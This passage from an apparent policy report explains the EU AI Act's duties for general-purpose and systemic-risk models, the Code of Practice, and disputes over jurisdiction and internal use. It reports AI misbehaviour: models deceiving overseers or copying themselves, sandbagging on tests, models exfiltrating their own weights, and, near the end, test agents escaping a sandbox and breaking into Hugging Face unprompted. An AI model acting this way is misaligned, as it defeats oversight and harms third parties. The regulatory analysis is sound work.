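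The lab found many of the summaries vague or incomplete. None of those it had assessed by August mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training, and xAI's summary for its Grok model did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. The lab grades summaries using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, which has 242 questions and gives more weight to those that matter most to readers. According to its *Methodology* page, the lab assumes a provider's statements are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a summary can earn a high grade for being full and clear without anyone having checked it against the data.

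Some gaps may also be lawful. The lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Sol derives from a model that OpenAI marketed before August 2025, its summary is not due until August 2027.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or the information for downstream developers, and those outside the EU do not need an authorised representative there. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must not charge for it. The provider must also publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that restrict companies with very many users, so many models that their developers call "open" do not qualify.

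The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are valuable to research and already offer transparency. If the Milan company used an open model, it would have no right to the Annex XII information, but it could run the model on its own computers, test it as much as it liked and keep its copy if the developer stopped supporting it.

Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because published weights do not reveal what data the developer used or whether it respected opt-outs. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for example, uses the Commission's template for its open model Apertus 1.5.

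The open-source exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Releasing a model openly does not make its capabilities less dangerous, and the developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Recital 112 notes that compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would normally need only a copyright policy and a summary. If it were trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, its provider would have to meet all four duties and those for systemic risk, unless the provider persuaded the Commission that the model was not among the most advanced.

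## What providers of systemic-risk models must do

The provider of a systemic-risk model owes everything that Article 53 requires and four further duties under *Article 55*. It must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, sale or use
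- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattacks

The article does not specify how much testing is enough, how many days count as undue delay or how much risk a provider may accept. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) cover testing and deadlines in detail in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, but leave the acceptable level of risk largely to the provider. They were among 13 independent experts the AI Office appointed to draft the Code. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments contributed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so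 far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

Following the chapter counts in a provider's favour but is not conclusive proof that it has complied with the Act. Providers can rely on the Code until the EU has a harmonised technical standard for these duties.

### The safety framework

Suppose an American developer plans to train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. It has signed the whole Code and wants to sell the model in Europe from 1 September 2027. It notifies the Commission on 1 February, shortly before training starts. If the developer uses all the time that the Code allows, its calendar looks like this:

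| Date | What the developer must have done by then | The Code's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Confirmed its safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 March 2027 | Given the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| 1 September 2027 | Completed a full risk assessment and sent the Model Report | By the release |
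| 22 September 2027 | Sent the full Model Report, if it first sent an interim one | Up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated the Model Report | At least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| 1 September 2028 | Reassessed the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

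The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company assesses and reduces the risks of its models. A framework is "confirmed" once the company has approved it through its own procedures. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy but does not have to approve it.

The framework must state when the developer will run quick, often automated tests during the model's life, such as each time training compute doubles or the model gains a new tool. It must also describe the developer's criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. For each main risk, the developer estimates when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. This estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The framework must also state whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, influences the decision to proceed with a model.

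The developer must assign responsibility for these risks by name or position. In the arrangement that Samwald and colleagues treat as sufficient, a board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and may not run research or product development. Internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, tell the board whether the arrangement works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) focuses on this division of roles, which it treats as the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying, and offers providers a checklist.

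### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code names four systemic risks that a signatory has to assess for every systemic-risk model:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for instance because it deceives its overseers or copies itself.
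- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include privacy, mental health and the concentration of power. The developer decides which of these risks are systemic for its model.

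For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and then gathers evidence. In one scenario, a person with some training in biology might use the model to obtain a dangerous virus. To test this, the developer could ask the model expert questions about laboratory work, or run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do with and without the model. The developer must also do open-ended testing, because a fixed set of questions can miss an ability that nobody expected.

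These tests are meant to find the limits of the model's abilities. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out those abilities as the attackers in the scenario, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to a version with few or no safety measures, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a virus may still be able to, and an attacker might find a way around the refusal.

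Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for testing most risks. The developer then uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Under the Code, the developer can give this estimate as a rating such as "moderate" or as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros. A verbal rating is easier to defend when the evidence is thin, but it makes two companies' estimates hard to compare.

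### The decision on acceptable risk

The developer must divide each of the four named risks into tiers, based on what a model can do. For cyber offence, it might define the tiers as follows:

1. The model can find known kinds of flaw in small programs.
2. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with some expert help.
3. It can break into a well-defended network without help.

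The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The developer then explains which safeguards it would need at each tier and why they would make the risk acceptable. If the model reached the second tier, for instance, the developer might require filters that block requests to write attack code.

The developer must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have underestimated the model, users may find ways around the filters, and the model may become more capable after testing. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, set a maximum probability of a catastrophe, or list abilities that models on the market must not have.

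The developer may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. A bad result during training could therefore require it to stop before it has a product to sell. If the risk is too high, the developer must take measures such as adding safeguards, limiting the release or withholding it, and then repeat the assessment. After release, it may have to withdraw the model.

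### Independent evaluators

Independent evaluators must normally test the model before release, in addition to the developer's own tests. They must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control, and they need relevant expertise and good information security. The developer must give them enough access, time and computing power to do the work.

The Code allows two exceptions to its requirement for outside evaluators. One applies when a developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to find anyone suitable. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

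The other exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The 400-billion-parameter model probably wouldn't qualify if it were the company's best so far, but a smaller, cheaper version released a month later might.

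A model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the other conditions are met. A developer can therefore justify releasing a new model without outside evaluation by using an older one that no outsider examined under the Code. The benchmark condition limits how much this matters at the frontier, because new leading models usually score higher than models from 2025.

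After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning where available. It must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. If the evaluators follow its rules for disclosing problems, the developer may not sue them or cut off their access in retaliation, and normally may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The Code gives some researchers a form of inspection access, though the developer selects them. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

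### Protecting the model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The developer must therefore set a security goal that states which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least criminals and other non-state groups as capable as about ten experienced professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and existing tools for major cyberattacks, but no prior access to the company.

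The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, given the model's capabilities. Insiders include the company's own AI models, which might try to copy their weights to another computer. The Code does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million. The developer decides whether to expect attacks from them, though the developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that no such service was interested.

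Samwald and colleagues list specific security measures. The developer keeps a register of every device that stores the model's weights, encrypts the weights in storage and transit, restricts entry to data centres and checks the backgrounds of staff who could access the weights. It also runs the model in isolated environments so that the model cannot easily copy itself. The developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase in protection as the model becomes more capable.

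These security commitments stop applying once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. As open models improve, this exemption will cover more of the closed models that companies still sell.

### The Model Report

The developer sets out its case for release in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model and how the developer intends it to behave, gives the test results and explains why the risks are acceptable. The developer must also state what would make that conclusion wrong. For example, if its reasoning depends on a filter that stops 99% of requests for attack code, it would have to list the discovery of an easy way around the filter.

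The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. The Office can use these samples to check whether a score reflects what the model did. Subject to confidentiality, the report must include any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer also describes its plans for developing the model over the next six months, so the Office learns about some changes before customers do.

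The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, redacted only where national security law requires. To avoid delaying a launch, a developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its justification for release and any information about major changes in the risks. In the example, the Office would have the justification around 1 September but might not see all the test results until 22 September.

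The developer must update the report when something seriously weakens its case, such as an incident or a better testing method. If the developer plans a change that would do this, such as giving the model a powerful new tool, it must repeat the assessment and finish the update before customers get the new version. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports.

The public sees less than the AI Office, which receives the full Model Reports. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive material. A hospital deciding whether to use a model may therefore have to rely on a short summary.

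### What can delay or narrow a release

A public call for evaluators lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, would take eight weeks. The developer can open the call while the model is still in training, but outsiders cannot finish testing until the model stops changing.

A bad result would cause a longer delay. Suppose tests in July 2027 show that the model has unexpectedly reached the third cyber tier and can break into well-defended networks. The developer adds filters, trains the model to refuse such requests and repeats the assessment. If the new tests take another 20 business days, the release slips by about a month. It could slip further if testers defeat the filters, because safeguards must withstand people trying to get round them.

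The developer could also release the model to fewer people. Samwald and colleagues list staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. A company can limit the API to vetted users, admit more as it learns how people use the model, or wait to publish the weights. In the example, the developer might sell the model only to established security firms in September, so they could repair software before attackers had the same tool.

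The Code allows staged access but does not require it. The developer chooses whom to admit and how to vet them, and nothing in the chapter obliges it to include European customers. If it admits paying customers in the EU, the model is probably already on the EU market and the Model Report is due. If the first group is entirely American, European buyers have to wait, even though the Code does not require the developer to exclude them.

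The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence or any other official approval before releasing a model. They notify the European Commission but do not need its permission, and they do not have to wait for comments on their framework or Model Report. The Commission also offered to work closely with signatories during the first year so that their models could reach the market without delay.

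The AI Office can still intervene. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions with the provider. If these are not enough, it can require the provider to reduce a risk, or request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that expects such a dispute might well postpone its launch, but that would be its own commercial decision.

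### Reporting serious incidents

After release, the developer has to watch for harm involving its model, including in news reports, research papers and posts on social media. The time limits for a first report depend on the kind of harm:

| Harm involving the model | First report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
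| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was directly or indirectly involved, which may be long after the event. Suppose attackers use the 400-billion-parameter model to write software that permanently damages a regional electricity network. If the developer discovers the connection on 9 November, its first report is due by 11 November, barring exceptional circumstances. Where appropriate, the developer also reports to national authorities.

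Two days is too short for a full investigation, so the first report covers what the developer knows about the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. An analysis of the causes, including any safeguards that failed, can follow. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report it.

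### Who has signed the Code

The European Commission's first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). By April 2026 it had 28. By September 2026 eight little-known firms, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, were no longer listed and one new firm had joined, which left 21 full signatories in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission gives no reason for these changes, but a company can withdraw at any time. The remaining signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe.

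The total is a weak indicator of safety, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. Most of the leading American developers have signed it. They also belong to the AI Office's Signatory Taskforce, which discusses how to apply the Code and first met in January 2026, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

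xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It therefore follows the same safety commitments as OpenAI or Google but must find another way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign any of it, according to Khayat of the law firm UGGC Avocats. The refusal matters more now that Meta says its Muse Wonder model matches ChatGPT and Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). As of October, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, but even an open release would be subject to Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk.

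No Chinese developer is on the September list, so Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed even in part. If any of them offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, it has the same four duties as an American provider. A company that has not signed may still meet those duties, but outsiders have less evidence for judging whether it does.

### Compliance without signing

A provider that has not signed the Code reports its measures to the AI Office and explains why they are adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares those measures with what the Code would require.

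The Code serves as a reference point even for companies that reject it. If the developer in the example had not signed and had used only its own staff to test for cyber risk, a gap analysis would show that it lacked an outside evaluation. The developer would then have to explain why its own tests were adequate. It might succeed, for instance by showing that an independent internal team had run more demanding tests than outsiders could.

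A non-signatory, however, does not have to meet the two-day deadline for reporting damage to critical infrastructure, only the Act's broader requirement to avoid undue delay. But it has less certainty about what the AI Office will accept, and it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models because the Office knows less about how the provider works.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline, but the extra scrutiny puts some pressure on the others to sign.

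Signing was especially attractive in the first year because, until enforcement began, the AI Office did not treat incomplete implementation as a breach if a signatory was acting in good faith.

### Who judges the provider's judgement

A signatory writes its own risk tiers, decides whether its model is acceptable and supplies most of the evidence that the AI Office sees, so two companies could follow the same procedure and accept very different levels of danger. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over.

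Martino Lena's examples are decisions that look technical but depend partly on values. When OpenAI tested the abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, the model refused some dangerous tasks, so it was unclear whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, choosing to risk overstating the model's abilities rather than risk missing a dangerous one. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model and relied mainly on its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developer intends. Lena accepts that such choices may be defensible, but she objects to providers not having to disclose them as choices. She also argues that better science alone could not settle them.

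Under the Code, a provider still has to justify its criteria and usually has to let outsiders test the model. The AI Office can also run its own tests. According to Mätzler, its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Leaving fixed limits out of the Code also makes sense, because a test that was demanding in 2025 might reveal little about a model in 2027. Martino Lena herself thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards.

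These checks should work reasonably well against a provider that tests carelessly or hides a bad result, but less well against one that reports honestly and accepts more risk than the public would. In that case, the AI Office would have to show that the provider's criteria were inadequate without a published limit of its own. It would often have to do this after release, when it could still have an API restricted but could not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

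Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make such value judgements. Each provider would explain its decision at each point, so the Office could compare companies and question the outliers. For example, OpenAI and a rival that scored refusals differently would each have to explain their choice. This would make unusually lax criteria easier to spot, though the Office would still have to decide when they were too lax. The Office must review the Code at least every two years, so it could consider the idea by about mid-2027.

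## How the rules reach developers outside the EU, and where they stop

Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is established or where its offices, servers and training runs are located. American developers cannot avoid EU supervision by being based in the US, as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web.

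For AI systems, Article 2 also covers companies in the EU that use a system and foreign companies whose system produces output used in the EU. If a consultancy in New York runs a forecasting program on its own computers and sends the forecasts to a client in Madrid, the Act can apply to the program even though nobody in Europe can buy it. Article 2 has no such rule for models. A model developer comes under the Act only by placing a model on the EU market, so most disputes about the Act's reach are about what "placing on the market" means.

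### What counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's guidelines give nine examples of placing a model on the EU market. The first eight are supplying it through APIs, downloads, cloud services, apps, software libraries, physical copies, copies on a customer's own computers and chatbots on websites. The last is using the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

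The Commission still assesses each case individually, but the examples set no minimum number of customers. One European company with a copy on its own server is enough for a model to count as placed on the EU market. A developer in California that opens a new API worldwide places its model on that market the same day, unless it excludes European customers.

The guidelines also identify the provider when several organisations are involved. If a consortium has a model developed, the coordinator is usually the provider. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository remains the provider, so Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, does not take on a provider's duties for the models it hosts.

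### The authorised representative

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it places a model on the market. The legal text in Better Regulation's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* requires the representative to be established in the EU and appointed by written mandate. The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate in any official EU language. The article does not prevent a provider from appointing its own European subsidiary.

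The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. It must keep a copy of the documentation and the provider's contact details for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to The Art of Service. It must also answer reasoned requests for information and cooperate with the authorities. The mandate must allow the AI Office to deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it, so the Office always has a contact in the EU.

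If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This duty could alert the Office to a breach it would otherwise miss, but the provider chooses the representative and presumably pays it, and a subsidiary acting as representative is unlikely to report its parent company. Even with a representative, the provider remains the target of any fine, which matters if it has no assets in Europe.

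Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

### When a customer brings the model to Europe

A developer that has never dealt with a European customer can still become a provider in the EU. Suppose a developer in Austin licenses its model to a software company in Toronto, which builds a translation app and launches it in France. Under the European Commission's reading, the model reaches the EU market when the app does, and the Austin developer must meet a provider's duties for it. The Commission wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act.

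The developer can avoid this by excluding distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the EU. If the Toronto company still launches its app in France, the company becomes the provider of the model.

The Toronto company would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. A downstream developer that becomes a provider by modifying a model needs to document only the modification and the new data, but the guidelines mention no such limit for a company that brings in an excluded model. If the model poses systemic risk, the company would also take on the extra duties for such models. Most companies that understood this would choose another model, so the rule probably works more as a deterrent than as a way of finding a new provider.

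The guidelines do not explain what makes an exclusion clear enough. An exclusion would be hard to dispute if the contract forbade European use and the developer also used technical measures to block European customers. A licence clause excluding Europe is weaker evidence if anyone there can still download the model, because the Commission lists uploading a model for download in the EU as an example of placing it on the market.

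The rule also has a weak basis in the Act. Under Article 3, a provider must have developed the model or had it developed, and the Toronto company did neither. The guidelines aren't binding, and a company in its position could ask a court to apply the definition as written.

### A Chinese open-weight model in a Dutch product

A developer in Hangzhou trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The model is therefore general-purpose but below the systemic-risk threshold. The developer uploads the weights to a public repository. A company in Rotterdam downloads them, runs the model on its own servers and sells an assistant that answers importers' questions about customs rules.

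The Rotterdam company is responsible for the assistant in every case. The duties for the model depend mainly on what the Hangzhou developer has done:

| The Hangzhou developer's choice | Provider of the model | Duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the weights under a free and open-source licence | Hangzhou developer | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Requires companies with very many users to obtain a separate licence | Hangzhou developer | All four Article 53 duties and an authorised representative |
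| Trains the model with more than 10^25 FLOP and releases it under either licence | Hangzhou developer | All of the above and the systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission accepts an objection |
| Clearly bars any use in the EU | Rotterdam company | All four Article 53 duties |

In the final row, the Rotterdam company probably can't rely on the open-source exemption. Under the guidelines, access checks must not unfairly discriminate by country of origin, and a licence that excludes a whole continent would be hard to reconcile with that. The company would also be breaking the licence, so the developer might sue it.

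If the Rotterdam company only fine-tunes the model on customs law, the first three rows stay the same. It would become the provider of a modified version under the Commission's one-third test only if it trained the model on nearly 7 trillion more tokens.

The first row describes many open models. The Act formally reaches furthest in this case, but it is also hardest to enforce here. If the Hangzhou developer never publishes a training summary, it breaks the Act, but the Rotterdam company does not take on that duty. The developer needs no representative, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact. Even if the developer removed the model from the repository, the Rotterdam company would still have its copy. An American developer in the same position would have the same duties.

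### Research and testing before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, so a company can try out and discard designs without treating each one as a product. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An example would be a hospital's trial of a diagnostic program on its patients.

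Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", even after they are in use. The exemption could cover a model that a university builds to study protein folding, but not one that a company also sells as a writing assistant, however many scientists used it.

The exemption for development is difficult to reconcile with the systemic-risk duties. According to the European Commission, a provider must assess and reduce a model's risks from the start of its large pre-training run. One solution is to treat the early duties as conditions for marketing a model in the EU. A provider would have to show that it had managed the risks throughout development, while a developer that never marketed its model there would not have these duties. This explains most of the duties but not notification, which may be required before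 the developer has a model to market.

It is also uncertain how much development the exemption covers. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists early experiments, pre-training and later training as stages the exemption might or might not cover.

### The dispute over internal use

Developers often use their strongest models themselves before selling them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly. Such a model might write code, review contracts or help to design its successor. Pistillo worries most about models helping to design their successors, because a company could develop much more capable models this way with little outside scrutiny.

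California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The EU Act has no comparable express requirement. Pistillo, of the safety research organisation Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act applies to internal use, but argues that it covers most such use.

He first considers AI systems. A company can put a system into service "for own use in the Union", which seems to include giving an internal coding assistant to engineers in Dublin. Their employer would also be using the system within the EU. If the company ran the assistant only in California but sent its research results to Dublin, the rule on output used in the EU might apply.

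None of this directly covers models, because Article 2 applies to providers that place a model on the market and does not mention putting one into service. Pistillo fills this gap with Recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs software, computing power and access to data to do much useful work, so nearly every important internal model would already be part of a system, and the Act would apply to the model too.

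He also points out that the opposite view has an odd result, because the Act could then apply to a company's internal systems that contain simple, specialised models but not to those built on its most powerful general-purpose models.

Opponents of Pistillo's reading of Recital 97 have two good replies. The first is that recitals can help to interpret a law's articles but cannot override them. Pistillo himself uses this principle to reject a broad reading of Recital 109, which would have widened the research exemption. The second is that Recital 97 also exempts most purely internal use, and a company could argue that this covers a model which only helps its own researchers.

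That reply is less convincing for frontier models. If a company relies on an internal model to build the next version of its chatbot, the model may well be essential to a service for others and so fall outside the exemption. Under Recital 97, systemic-risk models should also always be subject to the relevant duties, which suggests that legislators did not want the exemption to cover them.

Pistillo also considers a broader meaning of "placing on the market". The definition requires supply in the course of a commercial activity, and another EU regulation uses a similar phrase for goods that a company uses in its own business. By that standard, giving a model to one's own staff might count as placing it on the market. But he doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service, and because it is far from the ordinary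 meaning of the words.

The exemption for scientific research would exclude some internal models from the Act. Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products by its scale and purpose, two tests borrowed from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under these tests, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a model that finds ways to use a company's chips more efficiently would not.

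These tests help in simple cases but not in the most important ones. Scientific projects can be enormous, as Pistillo acknowledges with the example of the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how models learn may improve a product a year later. EU data protection law defines scientific research more broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court used that definition instead, a developer could claim that much of its internal AI research was exempt, provided the model had no other purpose.

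For foreign developers, where a model is kept and used may matter more than these definitions. Pistillo notes that how courts will interpret "in the Union" and "on the Union market" is unclear. An American company could keep a model on American servers and let only its American staff use it. If the company sent the results to Europe, the system might fall under the Act, but it would still be hard to say the company had placed the model on the EU market.

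The case for applying the Act to internal use is strongest when staff in Europe use a systemic-risk model or when the model supports a service that Europeans buy, and weakest when the model never leaves a laboratory outside Europe, however capable it is. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. This is sensible advice, since no court has decided the matter.

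### Release to selected partners

Some developers release a new model to a small group of approved organisations, either before a general release or instead of one. The Act has no separate category for limited releases, so the usual test applies, which is whether the model is supplied commercially on the EU market.

A developer that sells early access to a model to even one bank in Frankfurt has almost certainly placed that model on the EU market, even if it calls the release a preview or makes the bank sign a confidentiality agreement. If all the early-access customers are in the United States and use the model only there, the developer has not supplied it on the EU market.

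Many arrangements fall between these cases. An American software company might receive the model and let its engineers in Munich use it. This looks like use on the EU market, though the developer could argue it had supplied the model only to the American company. A contract that clearly banned use in the EU would help the developer's case.

The same American company might instead use the model in the United States to find flaws in a web browser, then release the repaired browser to users across Europe. The browser does not contain the model, so the rule about customers who build a model into a European product does not apply. European users would benefit from the model even though its developer had not placed it on the EU market.

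Free access for a public body is also hard to classify. A developer that lends a model to an EU agency for testing could argue that it is still developing the model and has not begun commercial supply. But if the agency used the model every day to protect its own network, the arrangement would look much more like an ordinary customer relationship, even without a fee.

A legal commentary on Mondaq treats Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model as an example of the staged access that EU guidance recommends for systemic-risk models. A release can fit that guidance without falling under the Act, because a company may take the same precaution voluntarily. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. Neither the delay nor the agreement shows whether the Act covered the model, because the AI Office could not compel any provider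 to grant access before August.

The market test gives developers a reason to leave Europeans out of the first group of partners, because including even one partner in the EU may make the duties apply sooner, while including only partners in the United States may not. A developer that already sells other models in Europe has less to gain from leaving Europeans out, because it must prepare for the same duties anyway if it plans to release the new model there.

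### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without internet access. AI agents built on the models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without any human telling them to. Arnold and Llerena (2026) stress in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident harmed a company that had no part in the test.

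Google and Anthropic have reported similar incidents, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, and legal experts now question how far the EU's powers extend when a model leaves a test. The AI Office has since sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The Commission accepts that it cannot enforce the Act against testing itself. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed official told Euronews the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The incident also affected customers in the EU, and the Commission compares it to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

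Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

Scannell's argument fits the wording of the Act better. The virus comparison explains why a regulator would want to intervene, but Article 2's test for models does not include effects in Europe. OpenAI did not supply the escaped agents to anyone and had tried to keep them offline. The exception for real-world testing does not fit well either, because it concerns trials of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to attack Hugging Face.

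The Commission would have a stronger argument if one of the models was already on the EU market when the incidents happened. Arnold and Llerena identify the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that OpenAI had not released. But Euronews, as Bot Mutiny summarises it, reports that the incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. The exemption for testing covers only work before a model goes on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not cover later tests of it, and OpenAI would have had to manage the model's risks throughout its life, including during tests with the filters off.

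The unreleased model might come under the Act in the same way. The Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so it could argue that the unreleased version was part of a model already on sale. That argument would fail if OpenAI trained the unreleased version in a new pre-training run.

Whether the Act applied also determines whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. The Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt. State laws in California, New York and Illinois set a higher threshold. They share a definition that lists four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena, who examined these laws, doubt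 that the break-in meets every part of that test.

The EU's rules therefore require less harm before a provider must report, but they depend more on whether the model is on the market. Herbosch (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, and concludes that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. If the next escape involves only an unreleased model from a new pre-training run, the developer will have a much stronger argument that it does not have to report it to the Office.

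## How the AI Office enforces the rules

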